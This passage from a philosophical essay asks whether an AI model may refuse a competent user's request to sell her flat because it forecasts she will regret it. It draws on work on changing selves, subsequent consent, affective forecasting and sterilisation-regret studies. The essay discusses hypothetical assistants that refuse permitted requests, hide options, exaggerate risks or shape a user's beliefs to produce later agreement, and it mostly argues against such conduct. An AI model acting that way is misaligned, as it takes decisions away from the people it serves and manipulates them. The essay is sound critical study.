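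An assistant with an excellent forecast can help her fill in the later scores and their probabilities, but the forecast does not determine what weights to use. With the scores in the table, keeping wins by 5.8 to 5.2 if the assistant gives her present self 40% of the weight, while selling wins by 6.8 to 5.2 if she gives her present self 60%. They can agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about what she should do. If Pettigrew is right that rationality permits both weightings, the assistant has not found a mistake in her reasoning.

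### Putting two selves on one scale

The calculation assumes that a 7 from her later self means as much as a 7 from her present self. Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures, which we can measure equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all her later self's scores would describe that self's desires just as accurately, but it would raise the threshold for selling from 5/11 to 5/8. She therefore needs a way to put both selves' scores on the same scale.

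She might give each self's worst imaginable outcome a 0 and its best a 1. Pettigrew objects that someone could then increase the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining new and worse kinds of torture. Looking for outcomes that she values equally before and after the change doesn't work either, because a full description of any outcome includes whether she has a settled home, which is what she will have changed her mind about.

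Pettigrew prefers to compare differences in value. Looking back, the woman might judge that a year of travelling has lost as much value for her as the difference she used to see between a year in Italy and a year in Norway. Two suitable comparisons like this are enough to put her earlier and later preferences on a common scale. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who has already changed, but the woman has to decide beforehand, so she can only guess what her later self would say or ask people who have been through something similar.

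The answer can also depend on how much detail a person uses to describe the options. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. On a simple description, adopting scores 2 at every time and not adopting scores 1, so he should adopt. He then divides adoption into two outcomes, one where Sophie is an introvert and one where she is an extrovert. His feelings about each will swing back and forth over ten years as he learns more about her. When he averages the scores for these outcomes with equal weights, adopting scores 0, so he should not adopt.

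He responds that people should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of their selves will ever care about. An assistant that compares only "selling" with "keeping" describes the outcomes in far less detail than that. If any of her selves would care whether she comes back to friends or to strangers, for example, the assistant would need to consider that.

### When the choice changes what she wants

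So far the forecast has mostly concerned a change the woman expects whether or not she sells. But selling might itself change what she wants. Her later preferences would then be option-dependent, meaning they would differ with the option she took.

In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and scores the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and score that job at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values and her score of 5 will stay the same. Assuming her past values get no weight, she should join the police if her present self gets less than 5/7 of the weight, and choose conservation if it gets more. At exactly 5/7, she may choose either.

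Bykvist gives two cases in which predicting gladness or regret may do little to settle which option to choose. In one, a philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever he chooses, he will prefer that life to the other. In the second, a woman is considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish she were single. If she stays single, her standards will be less exacting and she will wish she had married.

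The flat could fit either pattern. If the woman would miss it after selling and feel trapped after keeping it, an assistant that refused any request likely to end in regret would refuse both to sell it and to help her renovate it so that she could stay.

One might hope that better information would bring her possible selves into agreement. Bykvist doubts it, because what a well-informed person wants still depends on her character, and the choice may change her character. He suggests instead that each possible self should judge only the life she is actually living. To see how this works, take one of his sets of numbers and apply it to the flat:

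| | Her score for keeping | Her score for selling |
|---|---|---|
| If she keeps the flat | 0 | −2 |
| If she sells it | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to sell her flat. She will prefer keeping it whatever she does, so if she sells, she will certainly wish she hadn't. But she will like her life if she sells, and be indifferent to it if she keeps the flat. Bykvist compares the rating of 0 she would give to keeping the flat while living in it with the 6 she would give to selling after she had sold. Bykvist concludes that selling is better for her, because how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant.

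Bykvist argues that the unpleasantness of regret needs no separate deduction, because the scores are her attitudes to each life as a whole. The 6 already takes account of any regret she feels while living that life, so subtracting more would count the regret twice. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, agrees with Bykvist's positive solution, at least in its broadest form. If that solution is right, an assistant could predict regret perfectly and still steer her into the worse life.

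Bykvist's deliberately simple model assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and that all her preferences are informed and autonomous. It therefore cannot settle a conflict between her present self and a later one. It also has the awkward consequence that an option can score well merely by making her easier to please. If moving to a dull town would lower her standards until she loved it there, that would count in favour of moving. Pettigrew's method limits this effect by giving some weight to her preferences before the move.

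### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

All of these calculations need scores for lives she has not yet lived. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that people sometimes cannot supply these scores. Having a child, for example, may teach a parent something she could not have learned any other way, and may change what she cares about. Before having the child, she cannot know what it will be like for her, so she cannot say how much she will value it. Bykvist and Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), note that Paul rules out rational choice in such cases only if we accept what she sees as our culture's standard model of rational decision-making. Paul proposes choosing partly based on whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like.

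A year without a home might be transformative in this way for someone who has always had one. Pettigrew replies that she can treat her ignorance of her future values like any other uncertainty. She only needs to consider how likely she is to score the sale at 2 or at 9, as in the calculation that gave her an 80% chance of scoring it at 2. The experiences of people like her can help her estimate those chances, just as Harman thought that reports from others could help someone decide whether to open an unfamiliar box.

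Paul objects that a person who chooses like this is not choosing authentically, because statistics about other people have replaced her own sense of what her life would be like. This seems too strong, since someone can take statistics seriously and still decide for herself what to do about them. But to the extent that Paul is right, her objection applies more strongly to an assistant that refuses the woman's request because of such statistics, since this would distance the woman from her own decision even more than relying on them herself would.

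### The long-run self in economics

Economists have a similar dispute about government policy. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein appeal to what people would choose if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. In *Future Imperfect*, Le Grand (2018) responds to critics who think such arguments arbitrarily favour one set of preferences. He considers the economist Robert Sugden's criticism the most substantial. Sugden says that paternalists imagine an "inner rational agent" in each of us, and argues that this kind of agency has no psychological foundation. If he is right, correcting the woman's errors will not necessarily reveal a hidden preference for keeping her flat.

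Other critics say that paternalists arbitrarily favour a person's long-run self. Le Grand replies that policy-makers don't have to favour either self automatically. They can assume that most people want to maximise their lifetime utility, and ask whether people make mistakes in pursuing that goal. His example is Jane, an eighteen-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes. If she has the wrong figures for the risk, the government should give her the right ones and let her decide. If she gives less weight to her future, he sees little reason to call that a mistake. But even with the right figures, she may be almost unable to imagine life at sixty-five with a serious disease. In that case she misjudges how bad the outcome would be, and Le Grand thinks this can justify intervening.

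The same mistake could affect the woman's decision. Suppose she gives her present self 40% of the weight and thinks her later self will score selling at 5. Selling then totals 7 and keeping totals 5.8. If the true later score is 2, selling totals only 5.2, so by her own weights she would be wrong to sell. This is the best case for weak paternalism, but it depends on the assistant knowing both her weights and her misjudgement. If she gives her present self 60% of the weight, selling has the higher total with either later score.

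Le Grand also offers a defence that treats the two selves as separate people. Present Jane harms Future Jane by smoking, much as a factory harms its neighbours by polluting. Future Jane isn't there to bargain, so the government bargains for her. But Present Jane would not give up cigarettes for nothing, so Future Jane would have to compensate her, perhaps through a loan or a payment that Jane would repay later in life.

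This makes an assistant that simply refuses to sell the woman's flat look one-sided, because her later self gets the flat and her present self gets nothing. If her later self wants the flat and her present self wants to travel, a fair bargain might be to borrow against the flat to pay for the trip and leave her later self to repay the loan.

Sugden would rather rely on voluntary exchange. In an example that Le Grand adapts from him, Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine that she doesn't much want. Someone who predicts that she will come to appreciate it could stop her from selling it. Or he could buy it from her cheaply, store it for several years and sell it back to her at a profit once her tastes have changed. Both sales would be voluntary, and nobody would have overruled her judgement.

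A similar deal could work for the flat if a buyer gave the woman the option to buy it back. Le Grand points out that such trades are impossible for goods like health, which nobody can buy from Jane at eighteen and sell back to her at sixty-five. The year of travel is also like this, because if the woman stays at home now, she cannot later buy back a year of travelling at the age when she wanted it. She may still be able to buy another flat when she is older.

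## Whether later agreement can justify interference now

Even if the woman would be wise to keep her flat, that alone doesn't justify an assistant in making her keep it. Two arguments for interfering appeal to what she will think later. Davies argues that when someone's values are going to change, concern for her later values can justify interfering with her now. Other philosophers argue that if she will consent to the interference afterwards, that can make it permissible, much as consent beforehand would.

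### Three objections to paternalism

Davies wants to defend some paternalism without claiming that the person is mistaken about what is good for her. He addresses three objections.

One objection to paternalism is that it is arrogant. Outsiders may know more than the woman about house prices, but they can tell her what they know. She is the expert on her own feelings and values, so once she has the facts, nobody else is in a position to insist that selling is bad for her.

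Interference can also reduce well-being. People dislike others meddling in their lives and are usually happier without it. On some views, running one's own life is also part of what makes a life good, even for someone who runs it badly.

Another objection is that paternalism is disrespectful. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, develops this objection by describing three powers that people use when they act for reasons. Recognition is the power to see things as worth wanting, discrimination is the power to choose among those things, and satisfaction is the power to carry out the choice. A paternalist takes over one of these powers because he thinks he will use it better than its owner.

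In Cholbi's example, a recovered alcoholic doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could keep him so ignorant of alcohol that drinking never occurs to him, which would interfere with recognition. She could exaggerate the dangers, which would interfere with discrimination. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide a friend's invitation to a bar, which would interfere only with satisfaction. Cholbi thinks keeping him ignorant is the most objectionable, because it shapes everything he can go on to choose and shows the least trust in him, and hiding the invitation is the least, because it doesn't change his own aim.

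An assistant could likewise leave "sell the flat" off a list of ways the woman could pay for the trip, or exaggerate the chance of regret to put her off. Refusing openly at least doesn't interfere with her thinking. But Cholbi holds that hard paternalism interferes with discrimination, since it stops people acting on ends they have rationally chosen. On that view, even an open refusal would need more justification than hiding the invitation.

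In reply to the objection that people's powers of choice are unreliable, Cholbi argues that respecting someone means treating her will as authoritative because it is hers, whether or not it works well. As long as she is minimally competent, other people should largely set aside evidence about how well she reasons, much as a judge sets aside hearsay. Cholbi still allows some paternalism, because he thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. But an assistant isn't entitled to take a decision away from a home seller just because many earlier sellers misjudged the market.

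A forecast that the woman's values will change is different, because it implies nothing about how well she reasons now. Davies bases his argument on such forecasts.

### The person who spends everything on her youth

Davies borrows his main example from the philosopher Paul Bou-Habib. A young woman cares so much about being young that she will accept large losses in old age for small gains now. By seventy, she has no savings and poor health. She may still think the trade was worth it, or she may have come to think that she was wrong to care so much about her youth, which would be an evaluative shift. She may even have foreseen this shift at twenty and accepted her future regret as one more loss.

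Davies thinks it is acceptable for other people to make a young woman save to some extent, for instance by taking part of her earnings and holding it until she is old. He answers the charge that this is arrogant by pointing out that she is an expert only on the values she has now. If she says at twenty that she won't mind being poor at seventy, she is making a prediction, and people who have watched others grow old may be better at that than she is.

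She might accept the prediction but say that her later values will be mistaken. Davies answers that she would then be treating her later self as a paternalist treats her now, by dismissing the sincere judgement of the person who has to live with the result.

That seems right, since the spender at twenty has no special authority over what is good for her at seventy. But the outsider also has to decide how much comfort at seventy is worth a lost pleasure at twenty. In Pettigrew's terms, he may know her later scores better than she does, but he can't determine from them what weight to give each self. If he picks the weights for her, he is again open to the charge of arrogance.

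On well-being, Davies argues that the spender has two ideas of a good life, and that if the earlier one decides everything, she gets to run her life only while she is young, because at seventy she can't afford to live as she sees fit. He admits that forced saving makes her less happy and less free in her youth. But he claims that she loses some happiness and some control either way, so concern for her well-being is no longer a reason only against interfering.

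As for respect, someone who makes her save needn't think that she is incompetent or that her values are wrong. Davies would leave her alone if she were going to keep those values all her life. He is weighing two of her own judgements, which conflict. He compares this to stopping someone whose plans would harm others, which needn't imply anything about that person's ability to reason.

This may remove the insult, but Cholbi thinks paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, and the intrusion is still there. Even if the outsider explains himself politely, he still decides what happens to her wages.

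### Arneson's teenager

Davies arrived at this view partly by disagreeing with Arneson, another defender of paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Arneson argues that Feinberg made the best available case against hard paternalism and that it fails. In the example that Davies discusses, a teenager overreacts to a moderate setback, stops seeing any worth in his life and decides to kill himself. Arneson thinks others should stop him, because the good at stake is enormous and stopping him would hardly limit his self-determination.

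Davies agrees that they should stop the boy, but thinks this explanation assumes that the boy has judged his own life wrongly, which is the sort of claim anti-paternalists object to. He prefers to say that they may stop the boy because the boy will come to see things very differently. He contrasts this case with that of a woman in Belgium whose doctors reportedly allowed her to end her life because her depression was unlikely to improve. Davies suggests that, to the extent that their decision seems reasonable, it is because nobody could expect her outlook to change.

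The teenager's case supports Davies less than it seems to, because other views also explain why people should stop him. He is distressed and has barely thought the matter over, so his choice fails at least two of Feinberg's conditions for being fully voluntary, and a soft paternalist would step in. The spender is a better test because she is calm, understands what she is doing and has held her view for years. Many people will be much less sure that anyone may take her wages, and those who approve of compulsory pensions may be thinking mostly of the cost to everyone else if she has nothing to live on.

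### Preventing the harm or helping afterwards

Others could also let the spender spend and then support her when she is old, so that nobody would have to overrule her at any age. Davies accepts that this would be better, all else being equal. But supporting her later can cost far more than stopping her now, and he argues that if both are permissible, the people who would have to pay may choose the cheaper one. He takes the point from Bou-Habib, who strongly opposes paternalism.

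However, the cost to other people is not a reason based on her own good. If taxpayers would let her spend everything as long as rescuing her cost them nothing, then by Hausman's test their policy of forced saving is not paternalistic. The policy may still be fair, but it would not show that anyone may overrule her for her own sake.

This part of the argument does very little to justify interference by the assistant. If the woman sells her flat and regrets it, she will pay her own rent, and the company that runs the assistant won't have to house her. Unless she is likely to need public support, stopping the sale wouldn't save anyone else a large expense.

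### From certainty to risk

Nobody can be certain that the spender's values will change, since some people stay devoted to youth until they die. Davies therefore extends his argument to cases with only a serious risk of change.

He considers the objection that if her values never change, there is no later self whom others could fail to respect. He replies that the person they must respect is the one in front of them. If they care about her future preferences only when those match her present ones, they aren't respecting her. He also notes that we stop people from endangering others even though often nobody would have been hurt.

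In the minimal case Davies describes, others may at least have reason to interfere when there is a considerable risk both that someone's choice will leave her below some decent minimum and that she will by then see the choice very differently. He doesn't say how large the risk must be, though he suggests that a more likely shift in her view might justify interference to prevent a milder harm.

Davies illustrates the limits of his view with Jane, who wants a tattoo that she may later find crass and offensive. He would let her have it even if her change of heart were certain. A tattoo is unlikely to stop her living by her new values, and he thinks she could probably afford to have it removed even if it were on her face. Stopping her would do more harm than good. Many people who get tattoos young also still like them decades later, and stopping them would have deprived them of something they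 went on valuing.

Selling a flat could resemble either case. If the woman spends a fifth of the money on her trip and keeps the rest, she will return with savings and rent to pay, which is closer to Jane's position. If she spends all of it and is unlikely to earn much again, she is closer to the spender.

The 80% forecast doesn't show which she resembles, because it counts every kind of regret. Suppose that of a hundred women who sell, eighty regret it. Twenty-five of the eighty regret it because their values have changed, and five of those twenty-five are also in real hardship. Davies's minimal case would then apply to five women in a hundred. An assistant that refused all hundred would interfere with ninety-five women to protect those five.

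### The present self bears the interference

Davies's argument is weakest where he treats the earlier and later selves as symmetrical. If somebody has to lose happiness or control at some point in her life, he thinks we should ask when she would lose most. He does not think it matters morally that one loss comes earlier, or that she holds one of the views now.

But if the assistant refuses, the woman certainly loses something now, while her later self gains only if her values change. If they don't, she has lost a year of travel for the sake of someone she never became. Davies can require a greater benefit when the change is less likely, which makes this mistake rarer but still gives her nothing in return if her values stay the same.

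The two losses also differ in who causes them. When the assistant refuses, it imposes a loss on her that she has rejected. When it sells and she regrets it, the loss results from her own decision. Anyone who thinks it is worse to impose a loss on someone than to let her bring it on herself will deny that the two are equally bad. The comparison with harming others doesn't remove this difference, because a factory's neighbour never agreed to breathe its smoke, whereas the woman agreed at thirty-eight to what she may be furious about at forty. Davies himself says that he doesn't mean to treat the two selves as literally different people.

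One of Davies's reviewers asked why later preferences should count at all. If someone used to want an intervention but opposes it when the time comes, nobody would go ahead out of respect for her earlier wish. Davies replies that her former self no longer has anything at stake, whereas a later self has to live with the results of what others do now.

This is a good reason to take the later self into account, but the woman can do that too. The assistant could tell her what she is likely to want in two years and let her weigh it. To justify a refusal, Davies would have to show that the assistant is entitled to weigh it for her, and his replies to the three objections don't show that. He claims only a prima facie case for paternalism, which other objections might defeat.

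### Consent after the fact

A different argument relies on consent, not on changing values or on balancing one self against another. A patient's consent makes it permissible to operate on her. Cholbi notes that consent also answers the charge of paternalism, because the person's own judgement then supports how others treat her. Perhaps later agreement can do the same.

Dworkin suggested something like this in a 1972 article about paternalism. He described parents' restrictions, which children often resent, as a wager that the child will eventually recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. He called this "future-oriented consent", meaning that it depends on what the child will come to welcome. Carter turned the suggestion into a general theory in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). She used actual consent as the basis for a condition that she considered both necessary and sufficient for justified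 paternalism. A person could meet it by explicitly consenting beforehand or afterwards, or by being disposed to consent afterwards if asked.

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tries to revive the theory that later consent can justify an earlier act, which he says critics attacked so thoroughly that philosophers came to regard it as dead. He hopes it can justify, among other things, medical research on emergency patients who are unable to consent. He argues that each objection to subsequent consent applies equally to prior consent. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, he concludes that subsequent consent can too.

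### Consenting and being glad

Donald VanDeVeer, one of Carter's critics, doubted that subsequent consent makes sense. If a person has a right until she gives it up, giving it up on Friday cannot mean that she lacked it on Monday, unless causes can work backwards in time.

Chwang replies that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to press charges or demand compensation. People can take this attitude after an event as easily as before it. His example is a graduate student who cited one of Chwang's unpublished drafts and only then asked for permission. Chwang hadn't wanted the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and he said so.

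VanDeVeer also imagines a gang that knocks you out, so you miss a plane that later explodes. You are grateful to have missed it, but the gang still wronged you. Tziporah Kasachkoff, another critic, wrote an article on whether gratitude makes paternalism acceptable. Chwang agrees that gratitude doesn't make it acceptable, but says this is no objection to subsequent consent, because gratitude and consent are different. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be delighted and still want him to pay for the bag. You can also consent without being glad, as when you agree to go to a friend's favourite restaurant but would rather go to your own.

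If Chwang is right, the assistant would need to predict that the woman won't hold the refusal against it, rather than that she will be glad she kept her flat. She might be glad and still believe that the company had no right to refuse her. If she then asked for her subscription fee back, she would not have consented in Chwang's sense. Not holding the refusal against the assistant is probably less common than being glad, and would have to be measured separately.

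Treating "not minding" as permission is problematic. Chwang tentatively compares not minding to forgiveness, but forgiving someone implies that they did something wrong. If a man borrows his neighbour's bicycle without asking, and she later tells him not to worry about it, she has dropped her complaint, but that doesn't obviously mean he was entitled to take it.

His examples also work best when nobody has said no. The student hadn't asked Chwang, and an unconscious patient can't answer, so their later consent doesn't conflict with anything they said before. The woman has asked the assistant to sell, so her later consent would have to outweigh her earlier instruction.

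### Chance and changes of mind

VanDeVeer also objects that subsequent consent makes morality depend on luck. If a car kills the woman a week after the assistant refuses, she will never consent, so a refusal that her later consent would have justified turns out to have been wrong.

Chwang says we can judge an act by how things turn out or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If we go by how things turn out, prior consent depends on luck too, because someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed to an operation. If we go by reasonable expectations, the tricked surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who had every reason to expect later consent but never got it because the other person died. Critics mistakenly judge prior consent by expectations and subsequent consent by results.

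This answers VanDeVeer, but Chwang accepts that if expectations are what matter, then strictly speaking authority comes from the justified expectation of consent and not from consent itself. A surgeon who is unsure can ask the patient again. If the assistant asks the woman, she will tell it to sell, so it would have to rely on a prediction that she will one day agree to the interference she is now refusing.

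Chwang concedes that predictions of later consent may often be too uncertain to justify interference, but he thinks some are strong enough. His example is Mill's unsafe bridge, because a man who is pulled back from it will almost certainly not mind. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* (which uses "weak" for what Dworkin calls soft paternalism) explains this case without later consent. It argues that others may stop the man because his decision is impaired. Even if he condemns them afterwards, they were justified in stopping him, although it would be wrong to do so again. This holds only if they didn't already know he would object. An assistant that refuses the woman's request doesn't meet that condition, because she objects from the start.

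Kasachkoff asks what happens when people keep changing their minds. The woman might come to accept the refusal after two years and resent it again after five. Would the refusal then be permissible at two years and wrong at five?

Chwang points out that people waver before an intervention as well, and we can't always go by the last thing they said. If someone refused yesterday while sober and agreed a moment ago while drunk, yesterday's answer may count for more. Feinberg proposed following the most voluntary decision, with earlier decisions perhaps taking precedence in a tie. Chwang finds this reasonable but not decisive. He imagines a creature that loves its red hat and is confused for all but five minutes of its life. In those five minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang doesn't know whether they should obey.

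Feinberg's rule would favour selling the flat. The woman is calm and well informed, and has thought about what she wants. Her judgement in two years may be just as voluntary, but there is no reason to expect it to be more so, and the earlier decision would stand in a tie. The assistant might answer that she will know more by then. She will know how two more years in the flat turned out, but not what the year of travel would have been like, because the assistant prevented it.

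Rape is a much more serious test of Chwang's view. A man who has sex with a woman against her will has raped her, even if he correctly predicts that she will not mind afterwards. Chwang grants this, but replies that prior consent doesn't excuse the man either if she agreed yesterday and refuses today. He concludes that sex needs special rules, under which refusing at the time typically counts for more than consenting at another. A change of mind deserves less protection if, for example, Chwang has agreed to sell someone his Beatles albums.

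But Chwang doesn't explain why sex needs special rules, which makes it hard to know what else might need them. One plausible explanation is that some matters are so personal that nobody should go ahead over the person's objection. Where she lives and what she does with a year of her life are less intimate than sex, but much more personal than a record collection.

### When interference produces the agreement

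The brainwashing objection is that later consent can't be enough to justify interference. If it were, a mad scientist who grabbed passers-by and then brainwashed them into consenting to having been grabbed would have done nothing wrong.

Chwang treats this partly as another change of mind, and gives more weight to what people thought before the brainwashing. But that doesn't cover children raised in a cult, who may grow up to approve of how their parents restricted them without ever having had a chance to disagree. The same is true of children with ordinary parents. To tell these cases apart, Chwang says, we have to look at what caused the consent. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reason, but whether the man on the bridge later consents still depends on his rational faculties. Prior consent produced by brainwashing would be just as worthless, so Chwang denies that subsequent consent has a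 special problem.

He deliberately leaves open which causes are legitimate. This is a large gap, because later agreement usually has less dramatic causes than brainwashing. Suppose the assistant refuses to sell the woman's flat, and two years later she says she doesn't mind. She may have looked up prices and realised she could never have bought another one. She may have fallen in love with someone in the building, or stopped thinking about travel because there was no point. Or the assistant may have spent the two years showing her stories about people who sold their homes and were miserable, which is a particular worry with AI systems that can shape what their users believe.

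None of these causes bypasses her reason as a drug would, but only what she learned about prices gives much support to the refusal. The love affair is good luck that the assistant didn't foresee, she may have given up on travel out of resignation, and the stories come close to creating the consent they are supposed to reveal.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses a similar case from John Rawls. A psychiatrist is considering shock therapy that will make a patient abandon a philosophical belief, after which she will endorse both her new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks her endorsement is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. Howard explains that if the psychiatrist can only say she will be glad because he will have treated her, he has given a cause and not a justification.

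But Howard thinks that Rawls dismisses the endorsement too quickly. All our values have causes, and many of those causes are things that other people did to us without asking. A child forced to take piano lessons may come to love music because of them, and be able to explain well what is good about it. So showing that an intervention caused someone's approval is not enough to discredit that approval.

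### Comparing the possible futures

Howard's main example is a story from the writer A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and in old age the clown blessed him for it. Even if the father had correctly predicted this gratitude, it would still have been wrong to break his son's legs.

Howard thinks the father's prediction doesn't justify breaking his son's legs because it covers only one future. The father also needed to ask how his son would feel if his legs were left alone. The son would presumably have been glad of that too, and with good reason. His gladness about the broken legs is also suspect, because people who lose options often come to prefer whatever they have left, which the philosopher Jon Elster calls adaptive preference formation. The father had no way of knowing whether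 his son would really value his walk or simply make the best of it.

The later attitude also has to be about the decision, not just its results. Howard describes a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the parent should never have risked it.

Howard therefore proposes that a prediction can justify acting on someone's behalf if that person would reasonably be glad you acted and would reasonably regret it if you had not, regardless of which feeling would be stronger. Harman rejected a similar condition, but Harman was asking what a person should do, while Howard is asking whether an act is a permissible way to treat someone.

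Comparing how someone would later feel about each choice often doesn't show which to make. Howard thinks a deaf child could reasonably be glad of his parents' decision whether or not they chose cochlear implants, so they have to decide on other grounds. The same is true when someone would be unhappy with either choice.

For the flat, there are four possibilities:

| If the assistant refuses | If nobody interferes and she sells | What her later attitudes favour |
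|---|---|---|
| She endorses the refusal | She regrets selling | Refusing |
| She endorses the refusal | She is glad she sold | Neither |
| She resents the refusal | She regrets selling | Neither |
| She resents the refusal | She is glad she sold | Selling |

The 80% forecast covers only what happens if she sells, and many people who would have regretted a decision still resent anyone who stops them from making it. Suppose that out of a hundred women like her, eighty would regret a sale and fifty would come to endorse a refusal. Then between thirty and fifty would do both, and the assistant couldn't appeal to later attitudes to justify refusing the other fifty to seventy.

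Some of the endorsements would also be doubtful for the same reason as the clown's. A woman who has had to stay at home may persuade herself that she never much wanted to go.

Howard is writing about parents, who have to decide for children too young to decide for themselves, and she sets aside the question of who has the authority to decide. With a competent adult, that question is unavoidable. A refusal could pass Howard's test and still be wrong because the decision belonged to the woman. But if it fails the test, the assistant can't defend it by saying that the woman will agree later.

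Howard also asks us to consider every relevant future, and here there are more than two. The assistant could show the woman the forecast and sell the flat if she still wants to, or it could help her rent it out while she travels. If she would be glad of either, the fact that she would also come to accept a refusal is a poor reason to refuse.

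## How accurately regret can be predicted

All these arguments depend on premise 1, that the assistant can accurately predict regret. Unlike the other premises, this one can be tested mostly by counting how often such predictions are right.

A forecast of regret combines two predictions, and a forecaster can be good at one and bad at the other. The first is about what will happen to the woman and what she will want by then, such as whether prices will jump or she will lose interest in travel. The second is about how she will feel if that happens.

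### How well people foresee their own regret

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes a common error called the impact bias, in which people overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to an event. One cause is that they forget how much else will be going on in their lives. Another is that they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened, which speeds their recovery, especially from something bad. The woman may imagine that she would think every day about having no flat to come home to, but by then she would also have a job and friends to think about.

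In *Looking forward to looking backward* (2004), Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson tested for the same error in predictions of regret. In one study, students overestimated how much more regret they would feel if they nearly won a contest than if they clearly lost it. In three others, subway riders overestimated how much more they would regret nearly catching a train than clearly missing it. Riders who had just missed a train reported no more regret than riders who had missed it by a wide margin. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people make this error because they don't realise how good they are at not blaming themselves.

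These results don't show that people overestimate how much they will regret a decision like selling a home. The students and riders misjudged the difference in regret between a near miss and a clear one. Missing a train also delays someone by only a few minutes, while selling a home can affect them for years.

Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, tested predictions of regret more directly and got mixed results. In their first study, people whose reasonably high offers in a negotiation unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. In the second, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making*, students who had just finished a course assignment predicted how they would feel if their grades were above, at or below what they expected. Grades were higher than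 expected on average, and the students felt less delight than they had predicted but more regret. The difference in regret was marginal, however, and people who have just had good news are a slightly odd group in which to study regret. Sevdalis and Harvey conclude that people making decisions should discount the regret they anticipate.

If regret tends to be milder than people expect, there is less reason to protect anyone from it. Doctors who predict a patient's regret may make the same error, and they know less about her than she does. Gilbert and Ebert reported in 2002 that people also underestimate how much happier they will be with a decision they can't reverse. Doctors tend to worry most about regret when a decision is permanent, so this finding would matter a lot if it held for surgery.

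None of these experiments measured how likely a person is to regret a serious choice. The riders predicted how they would feel if they missed the train. A woman who says she will never want children is predicting a desire, and she could misjudge her chances of regret even if she knows how much it would hurt. To measure those chances, researchers have to follow people for years after an important decision, as they have with sterilisation.

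### Following women after sterilisation

Doctors often refuse to sterilise young or childless women because they expect them to regret it. *Autonomy, age and sterilisation requests* (McQueen, 2017) describes the case of Holly Brockwell, who first asked for the operation at 26. Doctors in Britain turned her down five times before one agreed when she was 30.

The largest relevant study is the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization, known as CREST. Hillis and colleagues (1999), in *Poststerilization regret*, used it to follow 11,232 women who had their operations between 1978 and 1987, when they were 18 to 44. Within 14 years, an estimated 20.3% of those who had the operation at 30 or younger expressed regret in a follow-up interview, compared with 5.9% of those who were over 30. The younger women's chances depended heavily on when they had last given birth:

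| Women aged 30 or under at the operation | Expressed regret within 14 years |
|---|---|
| Just after a vaginal delivery | 23.7% |
| Within a year of their youngest child's birth | 22.3% |
| Just after a caesarean | 20.3% |
| 2–3 years after the birth | 16.2% |
| 4–7 years after | 11.3% |
| 8 or more years after | 8.3% |
| No previous births | 6.3% |

Hillis and colleagues looked for warning signs of regret that a doctor could see before operating. Even in the group with the highest rate of regret, about three in four women never expressed any.

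These percentages are cumulative, so they include women who had doubts at one interview and none at the next. McQueen also objects to how the interviewers measured regret. They asked each woman whether she still thought sterilisation had been a good choice for her, and her answer doesn't show how strong her regret was or how long it lasted. He doubts that it identifies regret at all. That doubt seems overstated, because a woman who now thinks she chose badly does regret her choice in one ordinary sense. But a doctor who refuses to sterilise a patient to spare her years of misery needs evidence of misery, and a single "no" to that question isn't enough.

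Newer figures come from the National Survey of Family Growth, which interviews a representative sample of American women, and they vary a lot with the definition of regret. Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, counted only women who had reversed their sterilization or definitely wanted to. Of 1,549 women interviewed between 2015 and 2019, 10.2% met this definition. The rate was 12.6% among those sterilized at 21 to 30 and 6.7% among those sterilized later. Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, also counted women who "probably" wanted a reversal, and left out those who answered "don't know". Their figure fell from 26.8% in 2006–2010 to 21.3% in 2022–2023, when 13.5% definitely wanted a reversal.

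When Danvers and Evans controlled for other factors, including race and number of children, only a woman's age at the interview still made a significant difference, with older women reporting less regret. Regret may fade, or women may see less reason for a reversal as their fertile years end. The survey doesn't follow the same women over time, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

Studies agree that women sterilized at a younger age are more likely to express regret. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age*, a systematic review of 19 articles, reports that women who had the operation at 30 or younger were about twice as likely to express regret as older women. They were also 3.5 to 18 times as likely to ask for information about reversal. Part of that larger gap may be because they had more years in which a reversal could be useful.

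### What the women regretted

Some of the regret follows changes in a woman's life. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization*, a review of surgery to rejoin the tubes, reports that regret is more common among women who had few children when they were sterilised and women who want children with a new partner. The survey would count a woman in the second group as wanting a reversal even if she still thought she had been right to have the operation.

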